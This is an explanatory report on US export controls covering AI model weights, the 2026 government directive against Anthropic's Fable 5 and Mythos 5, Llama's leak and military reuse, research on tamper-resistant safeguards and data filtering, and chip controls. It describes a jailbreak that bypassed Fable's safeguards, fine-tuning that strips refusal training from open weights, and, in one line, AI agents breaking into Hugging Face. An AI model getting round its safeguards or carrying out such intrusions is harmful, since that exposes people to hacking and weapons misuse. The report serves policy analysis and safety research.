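Blackman and Flores have asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. They argue that the First Amendment covers code that communicates something from the start, as in *Junger*, and that the code's function matters only later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. Under their approach, the state must always justify its law, while Krause's requires this only after the publisher has shown that the code is expressive.

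New Jersey might win even if gun files count as speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did. Section 734.7(c) could survive on similar grounds, since it also targets function, but neither the Fifth Circuit nor the Third has ruled on it.

New Jersey at first declined to answer the petition, but the Supreme Court asked it to respond. The state filed its response on 25 November, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices have not yet decided whether to hear the case.

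## US controls on closed AI models in 2025 and 2026

Encryption and gun files escaped control mainly because their authors had already published them. A closed model should be easier to control, because its developer keeps the weights and offers access only through its own or a partner's service. The US government has tried to control such models twice. In January 2025 it issued a general rule on the weights of the largest ones, then dropped it before any exporter had to comply. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter that forced two models offline worldwide within about five hours. The letter stayed in force for 18 days.

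### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before it left office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but BIS also added an entry for models, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. It covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country.

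BIS would presume approval of licences for 18 allied destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and presume denial for the rest. The policy was this strict because anyone can copy weights with an ordinary computer, so a terrorist group that obtained them once might have the model's full abilities permanently. Companies with headquarters in the allied destinations would not need a licence if they stored the weights securely. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to the EAR. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model on such chips in Brazil would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Argentina.

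The rule put no new restrictions on API access, so ordinary foreign users could keep using models over the internet without receiving the weights. American companies could also let their foreign employees work with the weights without a licence. BIS wanted the world to keep using American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

The entry excluded all weights that count as "published" under section 734.7, however much computing was used to train them. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study the models' safety, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and governments could examine the models for dangers. These judgements applied to the models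 of January 2025, and BIS said it would keep monitoring the risks.

### Estimating training compute

BIS used training compute as a stand-in for capability because the two tend to rise together and developers set a compute budget before training. It chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve little.

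For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here *N* is the number of parameters (mostly weights) that the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

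DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek would have needed to train a model of this size on about 450 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. The formula leaves out some of the computation, but far too little to account for a thirtyfold difference.

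DeepSeek-V3 would therefore have fallen outside 4E091 even if DeepSeek had kept its weights secret. It was still highly competitive, which shows the weakness of a fixed compute threshold. As developers learn to get more from each operation, models below the threshold become more capable. BIS called compute a proxy and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

### How open models could loosen the control

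The rule also freed any closed model less powerful than the best open one. BIS reasoned that if anyone could download the best open model, nobody would have a reason to steal a weaker closed one. In the wording of the entry, 4E091 did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the most advanced published model, going by widely used benchmarks. The real threshold was therefore the larger of two numbers:

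threshold = max(10^26, C_open)

*C_open* is the compute needed to match the best open model. In January 2025 it was below 10^26 FLOP, so it had no effect on the control. If someone had later published a model that took 4 × 10^26 FLOP to match, the control would no longer have covered closed models trained with between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Their developers would not have needed a licence under that entry to send the weights abroad. A Chinese company could have loosened the American control in this way by publishing its own model.

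The rule controlled only closed models that were more capable than the best open ones, so it would cover less as open models caught up. BIS accepted this. It expected foreign suppliers to keep releasing stronger models, and thought that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would not work.

The drafting was flawed, though, because BIS described the provision in terms of a model's power but wrote the test in terms of training operations. An efficient developer might publish a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that matched a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Read literally, the entry would still have covered the closed model, even though anyone could download an equally powerful one.

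### What happened to the rule

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, which the new administration said had "stifled American innovation". BIS never enforced 4E091. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic letter says that BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of non-enforcement. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an agency can announce that it is rescinding a rule and stop enforcing it before formally removing it from the regulations.

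Nobody can say from experience, then, whether a licence requirement for weights would have kept them from anyone.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

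Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses the model's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called the administration. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions and did not provide details of the threat. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable.

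According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

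Neither ground fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The emerging-technology power comes with a process of public notice and consultation between departments. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to ask whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

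The directive also reversed several choices that BIS had made in the 2025 rule:

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Directive to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Sending weights abroad | Any foreign access to the models |
| Models covered | Closed models of 10^26 FLOP or more, with exceptions | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Foreign API users | No new restriction | Licence needed |
| The developer's foreign employees | No licence needed at US companies | Licence needed |
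| Allied countries | Presumed approval | Same as everywhere else |
| Equally capable open models | Ended the control | No effect |

### Why everyone lost access

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so checking internet addresses, which show only a user's rough location, was not enough. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could comply that night only by shutting out all its customers.

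The order added little protection against the countries that most worried Lutnick, because Anthropic was already blocking access from foreign adversaries, according to Axios. Their agents could still pose as users from somewhere else. A worldwide ban addresses that risk, but it also cuts off everyone they might impersonate.

The letter also shut out Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who were among the people best placed to fix the problem. The deemed export rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, so Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026) that such a ban locks out most engineers at American AI companies. They reason that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading companies are foreign-born.

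### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* repeats a Reuters report that the list had more than 100 names. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under control, so for four days selected organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public could not use Fable 5.

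He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, though Mythos 5 was still limited to approved organisations. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

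Commerce withdrew the licence requirement in two steps, without ever granting Anthropic a licence in the ordinary sense. The negotiations beforehand followed no published criteria. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No American law required such approval for a new model.

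Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive, as The Next Web (2026) reports. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so there was no longer an order in force to strike down. Courts sometimes still rule on a withdrawn order if the government could easily repeat it, and Lutnick's second letter gives Legion some support for arguing that it could.

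### Whether using a model is an export

If Anthropic sent a copy of Fable's weights to a company in France, that would be an export in the ordinary sense, and the only question would be whether it needed a licence. But API users only send a prompt and get an answer, while the weights, design and source code stay on Anthropic's or a partner's servers.

A deemed export requires a release, and the Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. BIS also issues advisory opinions at companies' request, and in three of these, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the position that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the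 House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members did not think BIS already had that power.

The government could answer that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. The Harvard essay notes in reply that a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the deemed export rule does not cover compiled programs. Distillation also takes an enormous number of prompts, so the risk is a reason to control bulk use but a poor reason to ban a Canadian lawyer who asks a few questions a day.

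A better argument for the government is that the model's answers are exports. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, which came out before the directive, points out that the EAR control know-how regardless of its source. A design for a missile guidance system is as sensitive in a model's answer as on a blueprint. On this view, the developer is the exporter because it decides who can use the model, and an answer to one user does not count as published because the public never sees it.

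The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, using plain questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the results don't show that the information would help anyone make a weapon.

This theory could justify stopping particular answers, but Lutnick's letter did not mention any. It imposed the requirement on the models themselves. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not say which controlled items the models help anyone to develop or use. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government could defend a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. He found the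 legal basis plausible, but he wrote before the letter's text was public.

BIS can probably control weights, and perhaps some answers, under existing law. Its claim to control all use is much weaker, because it contradicts advice the agency has given for many years. BIS could change its position, but a court would expect it to explain why.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The government had more to worry about than the bugs in Amazon's report, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have had those abilities. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that people would probably at some point find universal jailbreaks, which unlock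 a wide range of harmful abilities.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. This was a reasonable case for a short pause if officials couldn't tell on 12 June how far the technique went.

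Later evidence makes the threat look small. Anthropic describes the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When the company repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one instance Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She got the report from Anthropic, so she is not wholly independent, though her reputation depends on her technical judgement. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

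Other critics object that the government did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. An earlier version of Mythos succeeded more often. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, and the British results fit that claim. But they do not support the case against Fable, because nobody had shown that Amazon's technique unlocked abilities at that level. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, which suggests that it was not only trying to punish one company.

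The order worked as leverage. Anthropic had declined to withdraw Fable on 12 June, and within three weeks it had blocked the technique and made new promises to the government. But the order achieved this by taking a tool away from network defenders and cutting off customers in allied countries without warning. Before a G7 meeting, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology.

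### Whether GLM-5.2 made the control futile

The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that any business can run on its own machines. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this "the market's reply" and treat it as further proof that the United States cannot keep its lead by denying others its models. They also list an open model released in those weeks by the city government of Rio de Janeiro, and one from the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised it as free of export-control risk.

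Training a large model takes months, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. At most, the letter influenced the release date and the advertising.

GLM-5.2 could have made the control futile only if it offered what the letter withheld. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't compare its hacking abilities with those of Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic's own comparison does not include it. The comparison does include Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, another Chinese developer of open-weight models. Kimi found the same flaws as Fable and could write the same exploit. If Anthropic's results are right, a ban could not have kept the ability described in Amazon's report from anyone, even before Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

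If Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model, as Anthropic says, then no downloadable model could match its full abilities in June 2026, and keeping it from a hostile intelligence service had some value while that lead lasted. The 2025 rule tested for such a lead by comparing closed models with the best open one. Lutnick's letter included no such test, and the four House members asked him whether models still in public use, including open-weight ones, had the same or similar capabilities.

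GLM-5.2 is better evidence of the commercial cost. A company that lost Fable overnight needed a model that was good enough for its own work and that no government could switch off, even if it was worse at finding software flaws. An open-weight model on the company's own machines meets that need. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before the directive, so it does not measure how many customers the directive drove away, but it does show that they had alternatives.

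## Llama and the limits on a model after its release

The order against Fable and Mythos took effect within hours because Anthropic had kept the weights. Meta gave up that kind of control over its Llama models, first by accident and then deliberately. Its main American rivals, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generally keep their best models closed (Fortune, 2026). After releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to enforce its licence or ask websites to delete copies, but any other protection must be built into the weights before release.

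### The 2023 leak

Meta first released Llama in February 2023 to researchers, who had to apply for the weights. It approved applicants case by case and forbade commercial use. The models came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

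Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub, which then removed a tool for downloading Llama. But by 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest Llama model on a laptop.

Approving recipients one at a time gave weak protection, because any one of them could release the weights to everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that Meta approved 1,000 people, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Better vetting lowers the risk from each person, but every new approval still adds to the total risk.

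In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to nearly anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses.

### ChatBIT

The licence came with an acceptable use policy that banned military and nuclear uses, according to Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes*, and weapons development, according to a Reuters report in Daily Maverick (2024).

That report, from November 2024, revealed that researchers tied to China's army had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model and described it in a paper that June. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) says the paper's six researchers came from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. The tool was meant to process intelligence and help with operational decisions.

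ChatBIT was small. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that its base model had 13 billion parameters and that the researchers trained it further on 100,000 military dialogues. If the average dialogue was 500 tokens long, which is only a guess, they added about 50 million tokens. Meta had trained the first 13-billion-parameter Llama on about a trillion tokens, or 20,000 times as many. Nearly all of ChatBIT's general ability therefore came from Meta's work.

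Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* reports that ChatBIT performed about 90% as well as GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models. A model this small could come that close only on a narrow set of questions, so the figure is weak evidence of how useful ChatBIT could be to an army.

Copies of the Reuters story differ on whether the researchers built on Llama 2 or the original Llama. Meta never offered the original's weights to the public, so if the researchers used that model, they either got Meta's approval or used a leaked copy.

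Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. According to the Ghanaian Times, a spokesperson added that the role of "a single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. That is a fair point about ChatBIT and a reason to worry less about the breach, but it doesn't show that Meta's ban could work.

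### Why the licence gave Meta no remedy

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the rules by doing so. If a user breaks them, Meta can in principle end the licence and sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement.

To enforce its license terms, Meta first has to find out that someone has broken them. It learned about ChatBIT because the researchers published a paper, and an army that wanted to hide such a project would not publish one. Meta would then need a court with power over the defendants, and a Chinese court is unlikely to punish military researchers for breaking an American company's terms. Even if Meta won outright, the researchers would still have the files on their computers. If they had been using Llama through Meta's own service, the company could have closed their account.

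Export law offered little help either, because BIS treats weights that anyone may download as published.

A licence, like the encryption controls of the 1990s, is easier to enforce against a large business. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Such companies have lawyers, American customers and assets that a court can seize.

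Within days of the ChatBIT report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Fortune (2024) noted that the timing was awkward because the Chinese researchers had already put Llama to military use without permission. Until then, Meta's ban on military use had mainly restrained American contractors, who had reason to obey it.

### What Meta releases now

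Meta now publishes some strong models and keeps its best one closed. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, without releasing the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model without safeguards "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards Meta then added included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, as well as systems that detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over long periods.

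In August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay the same day warning against a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark and assessed it for open release under its risk framework, according to Verdict.

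Glimmer's licence is Apache 2.0, which Willison (2026) welcomes in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* as an improvement on the old Llama terms. This standard open-source licence does not restrict what people use the software for, so the Chinese researchers who broke Meta's rules by building ChatBIT could build a successor on Glimmer without breaking its licence.

In October Meta also released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Muse Spark Open had extra safety training because its weights would be open, and it met the company's thresholds for release.

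Meta cannot monitor what people do with Muse Spark Open on their own machines, so two of the main safeguards from April no longer apply on those machines, leaving the safety training. In its announcement, Meta describes strong safeguards and promises a full evaluation report, but does not mention any test of whether the safeguards still work after further training.

The best argument for the release is that dangerous help was already available elsewhere. In April Meta tested models on difficult steps in carrying out a biological attack. Muse Spark scored 50, and an unnamed open-source model scored 56. But Muse Spark led 67 to 53 on the equivalent chemical test, so the argument is weaker for chemical attacks.

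### Safeguards inside the weights

People who have a model's weights can remove its refusal training. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 that found this quick and easy. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from earlier research that later training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place.

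Some researchers have therefore tried to make safeguards tamper-resistant, so that they survive further training. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes harmful material. Another trains the model against simulated attackers. O'Brien and colleagues report that people can consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. In earlier tests, training against simulated attackers also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

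O'Brien and colleagues tried instead to keep models from learning the dangerous material. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using the full data for one and filtered data for others. A keyword search cleared the roughly 91% of documents that contained fewer than two terms from a blocklist. A small classifier then screened the rest and discarded those it classified as containing hazardous biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the keyword search had flagged.

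The researchers measured the effect with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being harmful themselves. Each question had four options, but always picking the longest one was right 46% of the time, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the models could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

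The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for a further 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the other safeguards. The table compares filtering with circuit breaking.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from memory | Worked | Worked |
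| Further training on harmless text | Held | Soon failed |
| Further training on relevant biology | Largely held | Failed much earlier |
| Answer included in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Further training, with the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

Combining the two defences helped against several attacks, but not against the one in the last row. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, which often increased the models' scores on the dangerous topics.

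The further training took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The experiment is good evidence that filtering stops a cheap attack, but it provides little evidence about whether filtering would stop a government laboratory with thousands of times the budget. The models were also small and, by design, not competitive with the best of their size.

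OpenAI had less encouraging results from filtering a larger model's training data. Before training gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, the company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several sets of biology data. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with another OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology. These results don't contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed far more, because a model may still learn a fact that it sees half as often.

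### What filtering can and cannot protect

Filtering training data works best for specialised facts that appear in few documents and that most users never need. A user who wants a fact the model never learned has to find it elsewhere and supply it in a prompt or through further training.

Filtering cannot stop a model from using facts that the user supplies. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a summary of a scientific paper along with each question, and the filtered models answered well. The researchers point out that someone who can find such a document could also read it without the model. An expert could, but a beginner may still gain a lot from a model that explains the document.

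Filtering also can't easily remove a general skill. Finding a security flaw in a program takes much the same understanding of code as fixing one, so a developer who filtered out everything useful to a hacker would probably end up with a poor programming assistant. Biology is easier to filter than cybersecurity because it overlaps less with what most customers want.

Filtering also suits closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give only trusted users access to it. The developer of an open model could not restrict access this way, because it cannot control what users connect the model to.

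### Testing for the worst case before release

Because none of these safeguards is certain to last, a developer can assess how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker with at most several million dollars' worth of computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build a similar one from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

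The results show why testing only the released version is misleading. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it did better than human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company asked before release, including whether an attacker could modify the model to reach "High" capability. In biology, High means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the modified model stayed below High in both biology and hacking. It did worse than o3, an OpenAI closed model already rated below High, on all but one of the company's main biology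 tests.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether gpt-oss would add much to what open models could already do in biology. On most tests, an existing open model scored about as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in for further tests, found that the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model. Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing models the same extra training, so their comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

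OpenAI was judging its own product, but it tested the model under much harsher conditions than an ordinary check of refusals. Its comparison with other open models is the weaker part of its reasoning. Every strong release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of developers could each truthfully say they had added little danger while the total grew a great deal. The baseline in the AI Diffusion Rule would have risen in the same way, with each better open model freeing more closed models from control.

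A worst-case test also goes out of date while the released weights remain available. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues judged the best models to be far less skilled than expert hackers. By July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. That month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and Uren expects open-weight models to become capable of similar attacks before long. An attacker can also take weights that the developer tested years earlier and train them with methods invented since the release.

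Open weights also helped the defenders. Safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack because the models could not distinguish its staff from attackers. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

### What hosting sites can remove

Hugging Face can delete a model's page, block downloads or close the account that posted it. In June 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher had trained on posts from 4chan's politics board. That stopped new users from getting it there, but people who already had the file could still pass it on.

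Limiting a recent release involves more than one site. Meta offered the weights of Muse Spark Open through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Hugging Face, and several other companies run the model for customers. Most of these businesses would obey an American court order, but Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that an open model has no "kill switch".

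Copies of a model are hard to find even on a single site. A host can look for exact duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, but changing even one weight changes the hash. Converting a model to another format changes most of the file, as with Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a version of Meta's model that runs in llama.cpp, the program Gerganov wrote just after the Llama leak. Names are also an unreliable guide. A user called arpecious has posted *Optime 30B*, whose page carries Meta's description of Muse Glimmer. Apache 2.0 allows people to rename and share a model if they keep the required notices, so Meta would have no copyright claim against someone who did that.

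Takedowns have the most effect on people who need someone else's computers to run a model. A company that rents out access to Muse Spark Open can watch for misuse, close accounts or stop offering the model. Someone with enough hardware to run it avoids these controls, and Meta advertises that two high-end Apple desktops are enough. Storage is even less of an obstacle. At one byte per parameter, Muse Spark Open takes up about 816 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a compressed version of Glimmer takes up 17 gigabytes.

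## Chip controls and China's open-weight models

A compressed copy of Muse Glimmer runs on a personal computer, but training a large model, or running one for millions of people, takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can supply. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Since October 2022 the United States has used China's dependence on these suppliers to limit the computing power of Chinese companies, but those companies have still published some of the world's strongest open-weight models.

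### The controls since 2022

The first rules covered both chips and the equipment for making them, because BIS wanted to stop China from buying advanced processors or manufacturing its own. BIS has revised them repeatedly, starting with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The December 2024 revision added eight entries to the Commerce Control List, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

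| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send China chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and data exchange with other chips, along with some chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Dropped the data-exchange test, so that slow links no longer kept a fast chip outside the controls |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking tools, including some made abroad |
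| January 2025 | Made chip factories and packaging companies check more carefully whose chips they were making |
| April to August 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, then agreed to grant them |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for some better chips case by case |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale |

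In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls by ending the presumption that officials would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must also screen out unauthorised remote users.

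### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia chips could still rent them abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to prevent this. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

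The rule controls the chips rather than the rental. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre takes on such customers after it has its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. BIS will decide applications case by case.

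BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800

According to Morrison Foerster, computing counts as significant above a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) rounds this to 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. At 40% of their top speed for training, 760 H100s would take about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which needed roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

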